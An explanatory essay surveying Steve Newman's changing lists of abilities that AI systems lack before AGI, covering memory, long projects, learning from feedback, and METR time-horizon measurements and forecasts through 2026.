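# Steve Newman on what AI systems lack before artificial general intelligence

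## Newman's lists of missing capabilities and how they changed

Steve Newman is a software engineer who co-founded Writely, the start-up that became Google Docs. Since 2023 he has written essays about artificial intelligence, many of which ask what current systems lack that people have. He measures these systems against artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described in 2023 as a computer that can do basically anything a person can. Between 2023 and early 2025 he drew up three lists of missing abilities, which overlap but are not the same. In August 2025 he gave up on a definite answer.

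Newman has programmed professionally since 1985. After Google bought Writely, he worked at Google until 2010, then founded Scalyr, a data company that the security firm SentinelOne acquired in 2021. He is now chairman and president of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a nonprofit that he and two partners founded in the spring of 2025 and that holds events and publishes analysis. In *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, he renamed his newsletter from "Am I Stronger Yet?" to "Second Thoughts".

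Newman judges AI by whether it replaces people in their jobs. Anyone can check whether people still do a given job, whereas an impressive exchange with a chatbot is poor evidence of how AI would handle the rest of a working day. He also cares about automation because it forces people to find other work, and because the potential profit motivates companies to build more capable AI.

A few terms recur in the essays. A large language model (LLM), the core of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from huge amounts of text. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the strengths of the connections in the network. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed after release. Any later information has to fit into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Reasoning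 models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, are LLMs given extra training to work through problems at length before answering. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, though Newman reserves the full sense of the word for systems that pursue long-term goals independently in the real world. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

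### The 2023 list

Newman published his first list in *I'm a Senior Software Engineer* in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. He went through episodes from his years working on Google Docs and asked whether GPT-4 could have handled them.

Newman could test one of these capabilities directly. In 2005, Writely had to work out which part of a document a user had just changed, inside browsers too slow to compare two texts character by character. Newman's program worked inwards from both ends of the document, compared whole blocks of characters at once, and used a binary search to find exactly where the texts differed. He gave GPT-4 the same problem in two sessions, one with the sort of hints he would give a junior engineer and one with very few. With the fuller hints, GPT-4 found all three ideas but never combined them. With very few, it missed two of the three. Every program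 it wrote was wrong, too slow, or both. Newman was more troubled by how it failed, because GPT-4 would produce a good idea and then drop it in the next attempt.

Newman could not see how to put other episodes to a chatbot at all. In one, a new search system for Google Docs and its sister products needed about six times the computing power his team had projected. The average document was accessible to only 1.1 people, so the team had decided to copy each document's words into a private index for each person with access. A few hundred files, out of hundreds of millions, caused the problem. Newman gives the example of a sign-up sheet for a company picnic. Thousands of people can see it, they edit it thousands of times, and it contains thousands of words, which multiplies out to billions of index entries. Finding the cause took months because the team had to think up explanations, change the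 code to record new data, and wait a week or two for each change to go live.

From such cases he drew six gaps:

- Memory: taking in how a particular workplace does things, recalling the right fact unprompted, and remembering one's own decisions and the reasons for them.
- Exploration and optimization: working towards a solution over many attempts, and noticing when to abandon an approach.
- Solving puzzles: finding the one true explanation of some odd behaviour, and gathering more data when the evidence runs short.
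- Judgement and taste: deciding on vague criteria or incomplete information, as when Newman had to choose among 14 storage systems at Google on advice that was partly out of date.
- Clarity of thought: understanding that does not fall apart when someone points out a mistake.
- Theory of mind: keeping track of what each colleague knows, how they like to work, and how far to trust them.

Newman doubted that engineers could close these gaps just by adding parts to an LLM, such as a database for memory. He expected that closing them would require several fundamental advances, each on the scale of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He also called himself far from an expert and did not offer the list as a roadmap.

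As evidence that GPT-4 lacked clarity of thought, Newman cited its habit of inventing prime numbers and its repeated failure, in a coding task, to follow the rule against checking a document one character at a time. A reader replied that both looked like side effects of tokenization, since the model receives text in chunks and has no direct access to single letters or digits. That may well explain the prime numbers, but it fits the coding task less well, because GPT-4 only had to write a program that handled characters, not separate them itself.

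### The lists of 2024 and 2025

By April 2024, Newman's list had shrunk to four capabilities. Amid rumours that OpenAI would soon release GPT-5, he asked in "What To Expect When You're Expecting GPT-5" whether it would bring real progress towards agents. He argued that agents would require fundamental advances in memory, exploration, robust reasoning and creative insight. Memory and exploration were also on his 2023 list. Robust reasoning is roughly the ability to sustain a long train of thought without going wrong, and creative insight is the ability to come up with something new.

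The third list, in *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, from early 2025, came out of a long dinner discussion with people from AI labs, universities and companies. This time the starting point was a set of tasks. One was a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an AI must turn $100,000 of seed money into $1 million of profit. Another was planning a child's summer around camp dates, age limits and the schedules of friends and relatives. Six abilities kept coming up when the group talked about where AI would struggle:

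- Managing complexity: holding a project's details and constraints in mind while planning it and again while carrying it out.
- Metacognition and dynamic planning: monitoring one's own knowledge and progress, and changing the plan or seeking help when stuck.
- Learning and memory: learning the ropes of a job from few examples, so that the new knowledge works as well as if it had been in the training data.
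- Leveraging external information: finding what matters in a mass of email, company documents or web pages, and weighing how credible it is.
- Judgement: setting priorities, allocating resources, and reconciling people who want different things.
- Creativity and insight: producing novel ideas, explanatory metaphors and stories that are not trite.

The group broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last problems to be solved, and that solving them would take significant changes to the design of the models. The group was less sure about the other items. A better prompt or the next generation of models might be enough for some of them.

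Newman's headings do not line up exactly from one list to the next, so the rows below are approximate.

| Ability | Spring 2023 | April 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking in and keeping new information | Memory | Memory | Learning and memory |
| Trying approaches and changing course | Exploration and optimization | Exploration | Metacognition and dynamic planning |
| Reasoning without error | Solving puzzles; clarity of thought | Robust reasoning | – |
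| Deciding on incomplete information | Judgement and taste | – | Judgement |
| Having new ideas | – | Creative insight | Creativity and insight |
| Understanding colleagues | Theory of mind | – | – |
| Keeping a large project in view | – | – | Managing complexity |
| Searching large, messy sources | – | – | Leveraging external information |

Memory is on every list. Reasoning is no longer a separate item once reasoning models exist, and the items added in 2025 are more about running a project than solving a problem.

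The 2025 essay opens with Jack Morris's quip that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it could reliably plan him a weekend in Boston. A mathematician commenting on the essay objected that the joke undersold mathematics. A person who proved such a conjecture would need to manage complexity, judge which paths to follow, learn along the way and have new ideas, which covers most of Newman's list. The mathematician conceded that a machine might find a proof by more brute-force methods, as in chess. An AI that proved such a conjecture would therefore either have several of the listed abilities, at least within mathematics, or show that some very hard intellectual work doesn't require them. Either result would challenge Newman's list, though he was always asking whether AI could do a whole job.

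### Marking the 2024 list

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 16 months after Newman's April 2024 list, and he revisited the four items in *GPT-5: The Case of the Missing Agent*. He saw no fundamental advance in memory. Context windows had grown from 128,000 tokens in GPT-4 Turbo to 400,000 in GPT-5, but Google had already announced a window of one million tokens in February 2024. He allowed that reasoning models arguably counted as the advance he had asked for in exploration and robust reasoning. He found creative insight hard to evaluate, but did not think its absence was what caused current agents to fail.

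Arguably, two of the four items were achieved in 16 months, which is quick progress. Yet Newman concluded that truly agentic AI seemed farther off than when he wrote the list. He called GPT-5, which had a time horizon of two hours and seventeen minutes, a wonder compared with GPT-4. But it still did badly in open-ended experiments, partly because it spent hours on unimportant side tasks. He explained that he had not thought in 2024 to ask whether GPT-5 would be able to set priorities, because models were then too weak for that to be what held them back.

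This gap was easier to foresee than Newman suggests. His 2023 description of a senior engineer's work includes prioritizing. He overlooked it in April 2024, but his early 2025 list puts setting priorities first under judgement.

### Why the list keeps changing

Newman's general explanation is that each advance exposes the next shortcoming. In "AI is Racing Forward – on a Very Long Road", from November 2024, he suggested that the real challenges might be ones nobody could name yet, and that people would notice them only when a model performed astonishing feats but still could not write a tightly plotted novel.

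In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (August 2025), Newman compared AI to the films shown at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference he attended in the 1980s and 1990s. Every year the films had some component that the previous year's had lacked, such as shadows or diffuse lighting. He would marvel at how real an adventurer looked in torchlight, and a year later, after seeing a new method for simulating hair, he would laugh at how cartoonish the old hair had been. Of AI he wrote, "I dunno what's missing, but something is". He still suspected memory and continuous learning (taking in new skills and knowledge while doing a task), and possibly judgement and insight, but he thought each of them debatable, since ChatGPT, for example, already had a form of memory.

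A list of missing capabilities is hard to refute if it can always grow. One reader made a version of this complaint to Newman in 2023, saying that people claim LLMs will never do some task because it requires real understanding, an LLM does it three years later, and everyone then explains that the task never required understanding. The film show makes it believable that experts overlook the next gap, but it doesn't answer this complaint. The graphics programmers kept each component they added, and nothing in the story implies that the supply of missing components was endless. The claim that something is missing is compatible with almost any result, but results can disprove a forecast with dates, or a claim that AI can't do a particular job because it lacks a particular ability.

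### The slow and fast scenarios

Newman had made a forecast of that kind on January 6, 2025, in *Are We on the Brink of AGI?*, which he also posted to the forum LessWrong as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. He defined AGI as AI that can take over more than 95% of economic activity from people at a worthwhile cost, including jobs that do not exist yet. He then described two paths towards it.

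Newman's slow scenario describes the slowest progress he could make a good argument for, assuming no catastrophe or deliberate pause. In it, gains from larger models and more data taper off. Reasoning models keep improving, but only at self-contained problems with clear answers. Because these problems make up only part of most jobs, solving them faster does little to speed up the whole job, an effect known as Amdahl's law. Agents disappoint until well past 2030. By 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone and has disrupted some companies and job markets, but the world is still recognisable.

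On the fast path, computers generate the training data, AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, and progress compounds. Newman thought even this would take several breakthroughs. One would probably let models keep and revise notes and to-do lists. Another would let them learn continuously, whether over 500 sales pitches or over a few days of working on one hard problem. Models would also have to handle messy problems that nobody can separate from their real-world setting. He had no clear idea how that could happen quickly, but assumed it would because the fast path depends on it.

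Newman counted one major breakthrough, the training method behind reasoning models, in the about two years between GPT-4 and o3, a successor to o1. He thought AGI needed several more, so it should take at least twice as long. That made the end of 2028 the earliest plausible date, unless he had underestimated several things at once: a run of unexpected breakthroughs within about two years, small improvements in training that led to large gains, and extremely rapid growth in the efficiency of algorithms. One breakthrough is weak evidence for a rate, but readers can check his reasoning.

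He also named signs that outsiders could watch for. Reasoning models would improve at tasks without clear right answers. AI would find the information it needed inside a company, resist tricks and scams, and spread beyond early adopters. People would trust agents with work lasting several hours, spending on data centres would keep climbing, and at least one new breakthrough would arrive each year. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Julius Simonelli, who read a draft, asked how Newman could know that o1 and o3 had not improved at tasks without clear answers, given that such tasks are by definition hard to score. Several of the other signs are also hard to score.

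The fast path had agents producing mixed results in 2025 and gaining real adoption in 2026, and Newman's later accounts of programming fit it well. In *Hyperproductivity*, from November 2025, he described teams that reportedly achieved more with AI agents every week, with no apparent limit. He started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that December. By the spring of 2026 he had about 15 personal software projects going, and people at software companies were telling him that one person now did what used to take a team.

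His view of AGI moved less. In *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall*, an episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution from that spring, he said that the models were amazing but AGI was still far off, though "far" might now mean only five years. He gave Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find security flaws and piece together working attacks on them, 300 points on an imaginary scale where the full range of human ability was about 50,000. He struggled to say which abilities made up the remaining points. He argued that the gaps appear only in serious work and that people do not think to ask AI for what it cannot do. His one example, which he called silly, was that AI could not take his place in a dinner conversation with his wife. He worried that he was wrong because he could not think of better examples.

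Newman wondered which skills besides coding and designing experiments go into improving a model, and whether AI would take much longer to acquire some of them. If AI did learn to automate its own development, he could not tell how easily superhuman ability in coding and mathematics would transfer to marketing, teaching or managing a team. He also did not know whether robotics would need decades more, as self-driving cars had, or whether a superintelligent system would quickly solve the remaining problems.

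## Carrying out long projects

Some problems are too hard to solve in one intuitive leap. People work through them by coming up with ideas, refining them, breaking the problem into parts, gathering data and asking for help, a process Newman calls exploration. There is always another next step, so they also have to judge when to keep tinkering with an idea and when to drop it. In his Second Thoughts essay about his own job, Newman described two habits that help. One is to test the riskiest part of a plan first, as a rocket designer should fire one engine before building the others. The other is to notice a bad pattern, such as patching one special case after another until the program is a mess.

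### The Writely test

The document-comparison problem that Newman gave GPT-4 is a small example of exploration. If a user changed "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" to "The quick grey fox leaped over the lazy dog", Newman's program read forward to the first difference, the "b" of "brown" against the "g" of "grey". It then read backward from the end to the last difference, the "s" of "jumps" against the "d" of "leaped". It only had to send "grey fox leaped" to the server. That included the unchanged word "fox", but the upload was small enough for the slow connections of 2005.

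The program itself was still too slow. A document of 10,000 characters took 10,000 steps, more than JavaScript, the language of web pages, could handle in the browsers of the time. Newman spent a few days feeling sorry for himself before he thought of comparing 500 characters at a time, which cut the 10,000 steps to 20. The browser still had to check every character, but it did so with fast built-in functions. Where two chunks differed, binary search could find the exact spot in at most nine halvings, by repeatedly splitting the chunk in two and keeping the half with the first difference.

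Newman saw no overall plan in GPT-4's failed attempts at this problem, and no sign that it recognised the main difficulties. GPT-4 reminded him of a poor engineer who pastes in code from Google and fiddles with it until something works. Tokenization, which a reader blamed for some of the errors, does not explain why GPT-4 kept dropping good ideas. These observations come from only two chats with one model.

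GPT-4 did much better on Writely's next problem, merging changes from several people editing at once. It suggested CRDTs, data structures for collaborative editing that did not exist until 2011. When Newman ruled those out, it recommended a free Google library for comparing and merging texts. The library turned out to come from Google Docs, the product Newman had asked GPT-4 how to build.

### Learning from finished work

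Newman offered an explanation for this contrast in the summer of 2023, in *Process vs. Product*. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. LLMs learn from finished work. They see books and working code, but very little of the outlining, editing and debugging that went into them.
2. Complex tasks depend on those intermediate steps.
3. Examples of the steps are scarce, and developers may have to gather them separately for each kind of task.
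4. Therefore, scaling up next-word prediction will not be enough to reach AGI.

Newman illustrated the first premise with long multiplication. Schools teach children a method and have them practise it, whereas an LLM mostly sees problems with their answers. GPT-4 failed all ten attempts to multiply 3,523 by 5,573. To illustrate the second, he imagined a textbook writer who realises halfway through a chapter that it depends on an idea planned for later. The writer needs to go back and revise the outline, but a next-word predictor can only add another word.

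Newman also complained that training gives every word equal weight. If the original text says the capital of France is Paris, versions that say "capital city" or "Rome" each differ from it by one word. He concluded that a model puts at least as much effort into matching style as into getting facts right. He cited a Microsoft researcher's remark that reasoning comes up only once every twenty or thirty words.

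Developers could get examples of the steps by watching people work. Google had trained a coding tool on the sequence of edits that programmers made, and when the tool started from a blank file, it built up a program in stages, much as a person would. But the training data did not include what a programmer was thinking during a five-minute pause, and a model that imitates people is unlikely to become much better than they are.

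The alternative was to let a model practise. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned from 30 million moves by human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Its results were easy to judge because every game of Go has a winner, but it is much harder to judge which of a million computer-written novels is best. Newman thought developers might have to solve this problem separately for each skill, just as people have training programmes for thousands of careers.

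He also rejected a popular shortcut, in which an LLM breaks a task into steps and then handles each step in a separate call. Auto-GPT worked this way, and people had found few practical uses for it. Newman objected that nobody can list all the steps of a hard project in advance, and that each call would need a long, legalistic prompt. The prompt for one chapter of a textbook would have to specify which concepts earlier chapters had introduced, which ideas later ones would need, what style to follow, and what to do if the model found a gap. Ordinary writing contains few instructions like that, so he doubted LLMs would follow them well.

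### Three ways he could be wrong

Newman did not expect something like GPT-6 or GPT-7 to count as AGI, but he named three ways it could happen:

- Human-like learning: a breakthrough might let models learn from as little data as people do. Developers could then train an AI software engineer by enrolling it in a computer science degree. Newman called this the real wild card, but thought AGI would take more than one such breakthrough.
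- Talking through the problem: LLMs might become good enough to work through a complex task step by step, perhaps with relevant examples added to their training. He was fairly sceptical, and thought this would still require training on particular tasks.
- Pattern-matching: a model might see so many finished products that it could produce a textbook or a better algorithm in one go. His intuition was that deep issues of computational complexity made this unlikely. If it did happen, it would mean that even years of work on a hard problem only remix what people have done before.

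Reasoning models are clearly a case of the second. They write out a long train of thought, in which they can try an approach, find a mistake and go back. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some idea of how much this matters. It covers 43 benchmarks on which models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Models like GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes on these, and that horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Something like the third route therefore exists, but it has not taken models very far. When models can reason at length and use tools, their time horizons on software tasks reach many hours, although those are different tests.

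It is harder to say whether reasoning models count as scaling or as the new kind of training that Newman called for. I'd

 say mostly the new training. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning: a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is broadly the method Newman described for AlphaGo, applied to mathematics and code. Companies then scaled it up, so scaling played a part too.

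The results also fit his premise about training data. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research organisation Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in several measures of AI progress. The three that showed one were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Epoch AI cautions that other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. Newman was probably too pessimistic about having to solve the training problem skill by skill, since one general method worked across much of mathematics and programming. But his question about how to score a million novels is still a good one.

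### Why models stopped growing

Newman thought that scaling might not be over. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model was at least ten times larger than the one before, and OpenAI trained it on roughly ten times as much data. The best public estimate is that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion weights. In his August 2025 Second Thoughts essay, two and a half years after GPT-4, Newman wrote that it was not clear that any company had deployed a larger model, though GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 might be somewhat larger.

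Some people took this as a sign that scaling had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Newman suggested that companies might have no use for a larger model yet, because they already lacked the computing power to serve all their customers. Customers would use a smarter model more, and each answer would cost more to produce. If he was right, models might not grow much until companies had built enough data centres to meet demand.

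That same month, Greenblatt (2025) pointed out in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs had been much bigger than GPT-4's and that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Progress was still only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. This does not contradict Newman, because a company can use more computing power for training without making the model larger. It does suggest that more computing power was bringing steady gains.

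### One bit per attempt

By August 2025, Newman was less worried about finding examples of the steps than about how little a model learns from practice. He wrote that when a developer trains a model on whether it succeeds or fails, each attempt yields roughly one bit of learning, whereas a model learning to predict text gets feedback on every word. One bit per attempt is workable when tasks take seconds or minutes, but a model practicing on month-long projects could learn just one bit a month.

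Information theory makes this more precise. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the result of an attempt carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. At a success rate of 50%, this is exactly 1 bit. At 1%, it is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits, because almost every attempt ends in the failure that everyone expected. A developer would need about 12 attempts to get a single bit. Newman's figure is therefore a best case, and a model that is just starting to learn very long tasks will usually be well below it.

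Developers may not have to wait a month for each result when they train a model on month-long projects, because a month is how long the project takes a person, and a model may finish much sooner. Developers can also run many attempts in parallel. A thousand attempts with a 1% success rate yield about 80 bits of information in the time that one attempt takes, although the developer still pays for every attempt.

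Graded feedback also helps. If a program has to pass 100 tests, a list of the ones it passed can provide up to 100 bits of information, and the total number passed can provide up to 6.7 bits. The real figures will be lower, since tests often pass or fail together. This only works if someone can write good tests, which is easier for code than for a novel.

Developers can also start with tasks short enough for the model to complete about half the time, and lengthen them as it improves. Newman noted in 2023 that training a network on one task often gives it a head start on another. But he also thought larger tasks require new high-level skills. With two months for a project, he might spend the first two weeks building prototypes or taking a course, which might not make sense if he had only one month. Short tasks give a model little chance to learn that kind of planning.

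AlphaGo's success shows that one bit of feedback per attempt can be enough when each attempt takes little time and computation. It learned only from whether it won or lost each game against itself, but it played an enormous number of games. Newman's argument is best read as a warning about how much time and computation it would take to train a model for long projects, which depends on how much of what the model learns from short tasks carries over to long ones.

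### Do longer tasks get easier?

The best-known evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks and introduced METR's time horizon measure. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people need for a task. The model's time horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

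When Newman wrote about the trend in August 2025, time horizons had been doubling about every seven months for more than five years. He found this steadiness puzzling. A robot that can assemble 10 Ikea bookshelves can assemble 20, and he wondered why a model that can do a 10-minute project should fail at a 20-minute one. He guessed that large tasks contain smaller tasks of many sizes, and that larger tasks tend to need harder skills. Because the mix varies from task to task, he thought, the overall trend is smooth.

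Newman saw no clear reason to expect the doublings in time horizon to get easier, though he did not expect them to get harder either. Some people expect time horizons to double faster and faster, reasoning that anyone who can carry out a one-month project is nearly ready for a two-month one. Newman said in a footnote that the doubling time might recently have fallen to four months, but he thought there was too little data to be sure.

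The faster figure has held up better. GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours and 17 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The increase from GPT-5's figure to 27 hours is 11.8-fold over 15 months, or one doubling every 4.2 months. A seven-month doubling time would have brought the figure to only about 10 hours.

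This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Changing the tasks can change the trend even when the models are the same. In an earlier update, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 with the new tasks.

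The time horizons are less certain than their rate of growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

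Forecasters have had trouble predicting how quickly time horizons will grow. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached about five hours. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to her original forecast, though it was measured on new and harder tasks.

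Faster doubling does not show that each doubling is easier, since time horizons also double faster if models improve faster, for example because companies spend more on reinforcement learning. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this more directly, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range each doubling in length added about the same amount. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

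Fithian's result supports Newman's doubt, at least for tasks of the lengths in the data. It also suggests that the recent speed-up came from models improving faster, which might not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so no slowdown had appeared by November.

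### Splitting up a long project

In August 2025, Newman raised a new objection to dividing a long project into day-sized pieces, even if models can handle tasks of about that length. When he finishes part of a software project, he understands the problem slightly better and may have found a handy way to test something. Twenty such small lessons might eventually lead him to rethink his whole approach. If a separate agent does each part and its memory is then wiped, the lessons are lost.

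A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued the opposite. Once models can handle tasks of a certain length, a coordinating program should be able to split a project of any size into pieces of that length, and time horizons on well-specified tasks should then rise very steeply. The commenter tentatively guessed that eight hours would be long enough for most tasks. METR's central estimates passed eight hours in early 2026, and time horizons have grown quickly since then, but far less steeply than the commenter expected.

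AI agents have nonetheless completed some coding tasks that would take people weeks. In early results from the MirrorCode benchmark, which METR announced in April 2026, they reimplemented a program of 16,000 lines. Copying an existing program suits this approach unusually well because the original already settles what each part has to do, and lessons from one part are less likely to upset the plan for the rest. Newman's objection applies more to projects where people work out what they want as they go. Real work also seems to be much harder for AI than the benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's tasks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own research work.

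## Memory and learning on the job

The small lessons of a long project help only someone who remembers them. In his 2023 Second Thoughts essay *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, Newman argued that LLMs needed long-term memory built into their design, and that the add-ons available at the time would not be enough.

### The broken cable box

In Newman's example, a man's cable box dies, cutting off his television and internet, and a technician is due the next afternoon. The man has a planning session then, so he checks the calendar of his wife, Alice, and sees that she has a client meeting. He decides that his colleague Bob can cover for him and makes a note to tell Bob. He remembers that the last technician struggled to park, so he decides to ask Alice to take the car to work to free their parking space. A new episode of a show they follow comes out that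 night, and he can stream it on a laptop through his phone and connect the laptop to the television.

Newman uses the story to separate several kinds of memory:

- Prospective memory: remembering what one has to do in the future, such as attend the planning session.
- Semantic memory: facts about the world, such as who will be at the session and that Bob is a good stand-in.
- Episodic memory: particular experiences, such as the last technician's trouble with parking.
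- Procedural memory: learned skills, such as getting a laptop to play on a television.
- External memory: information kept outside the head, such as Alice's calendar and the note about Bob.

The man checks the calendar on purpose, but he remembers the parking problem without being asked about it. The memory comes through a chain of associations: a technician will probably drive and need to park, and parking was a problem last time. Newman thinks this matters because the man would not have known to look for the fact, so a search tool would have been little help.

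In office work, too, a manager has to explain far more to a new hire than to a colleague of ten years, even if their careers have been equally long. Newman attributes the whole difference to what the colleague remembers.

### Where a 2023 chatbot could keep information

Because an LLM's weights stay fixed after release, they can store how sorting algorithms work, but not what a team decided last Tuesday.

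The context window can hold last Tuesday's decision, but Newman doubted that models could use a long window well. He cited *Lost in the Middle*, a paper that found models often missed information in the middle of a long input. The window also took in every word, important or not, and dropped the oldest words first when it filled up.

A vector database is a separate store that a program can search by meaning. A neural network turns each entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that entries on similar subjects get similar numbers. If a shopper asks a chatbot for Nerf guns with a high fire rate, the program finds the five or so product descriptions whose numbers are closest to the question's and pastes them into the context window. Newman objected that the model could not link, edit or delete entries. He also doubted that similarity was a good enough guide to relevance. For example,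 the memories that the last technician couldn't park and that his name was Chip are both about a technician's visit, but only the first is useful.

His simplest example is a to-do list. Suppose a chatbot saves everything it writes in a vector database. It writes a note to do a task, and later a note that the task is done. Both notes stay in the database forever. To find unfinished tasks, the chatbot has to retrieve all the old notes and match them up, and eventually they will no longer fit in the context window. An engineer could write special code for to-do lists, but that would solve only this one problem. Newman admitted he had no practical experience with vector databases.

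Plugins are outside programs that a model can call, such as a web search or an ordinary database. Such a database handles the to-do list easily, because the model can delete a row. But the model has to issue the right command at the right time, in every kind of work it might do. Newman thought that teaching it to do this would take a major advance in training.

When a model retrieves information from a database or plugin, it has to process that information as text. Newman compared this to having an assistant read one's memories aloud, a word at a time.

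### The case for building memory in

Newman described thinking as a loop of selecting relevant information and processing it. He thought the selection was often the hard part. He had heard a Microsoft researcher describe giving an LLM a shop's monthly sales, which were flat except for a rise in December, and asking whether an advertisement in early December had caused the rise. The model answered that it probably had. Its answer didn't account for the fact that people buy more in December anyway, which the model could surely have understood if someone had mentioned it.

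For short-term memory, LLMs already had a good method of selection, called attention. For the token it is working on, the network computes a list of numbers *q*, the query. Each token *i* in the context has a list *kᵢ*, the key. The share of attention that goes to token *i* is

aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where *d* is the length of each list. Tokens whose keys match the query get most of the attention. Because the model's own weights produce the queries and keys, training the model to predict text also trains it in what to look up. A vector database compares lists of numbers too, but the LLM's training normally has no effect on how it does so. Newman wanted long-term memory to be part of the network and its training in the way attention is, and thought this would take one or more breakthroughs.

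Newman gave several reasons to expect memory to be harder than attention. The model would have to pick a few facts out of a few million instead of a few thousand, so it would need to be 1,000 times more selective without costing 1,000 times as much. It could not keep everything, so it would have to learn to revise and delete. Feedback could be very slow. A novelist who spends two years on a book may find at the end that the problem was how they organised their notes at the beginning. People also have separate skills for using external memory, such as knowing where to look something up.

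He also pointed to the brain, which has about 100 trillion connections, some 55 times as many as GPT-4 reportedly has, arranged much less regularly. This is the weakest of his reasons, because counting connections is a poor way to estimate how much a system can remember. By August 2025 he was asking how LLMs with so few connections manage to remember far more facts than any person. He suggested that they may learn things in a shallower way that takes less space but is harder to apply to anything new.

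### From memory to learning

Memory, continuous learning and sample-efficient learning are easy to confuse. A support worker who can look up every past ticket has a good memory. If she also gets better at diagnosing faults as she works, she is learning continuously, and if twenty tickets are enough to teach her, she is learning sample-efficiently. *Continual Learning*, a blog post about a definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, notes that storage might be enough for a system that already had every skill it needed. Any other system has to change how it works based on what it has stored. Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI at effectively zero even on storage.

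Newman's 2023 essay is mostly about storing and finding information, but by early 2025 he defined the gap in terms of learning. The dinner guests in Am I Stronger Yet? agreed that continuous, sample-efficient learning and sophisticated memory would require significant advances in architecture. They knew of no benchmark that tested continuous learning.

In his August 2025 Second Thoughts essay, Newman discussed the two kinds of learning separately but suggested that even keeping track of a project involves both. They are connected because a model learning from a project has to learn from far less data than the tens of trillions of tokens developers use to train leading models. Learning from little data matters even more if, as Newman argued, a model learns only about one bit of information from succeeding or failing at a task.

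He compared current models to people on their first day in a job, who don't know where anything is or whom to ask. People get past this stage, but he wrote that models do all their work in their first hour. Dwarkesh Patel drew a similar conclusion from how AI companies spend their money. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he described a supply chain of firms that build practice environments to teach AI models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He reasoned that nobody would need to teach them these skills beforehand if they would soon be able to learn on the job.

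Some people expect that once models can learn on the job, companies will place copies as apprentices in every profession and merge what they learn into one model. Newman was not sure this would work. If one copy spent months working as an accountant and another as a therapist, their weights might change in incompatible ways. He compared combining them to the botched merger of man and insect in the film *The Fly*. The accounting copy would also have learned clients' secrets, which someone would have to remove. These objections are strongest if the copies learn by changing their weights. If they keep written notes, another copy can read them, and an editor can remove the names.

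### Teenagers and Waymo

Newman's best-known example of sample efficiency is driving. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, whereas Waymo's cars had logged millions of hours and were still learning to handle motorways and snow. A reader replied that learning to drive takes about fifteen years, because a week-old baby couldn't do what the teenager does.

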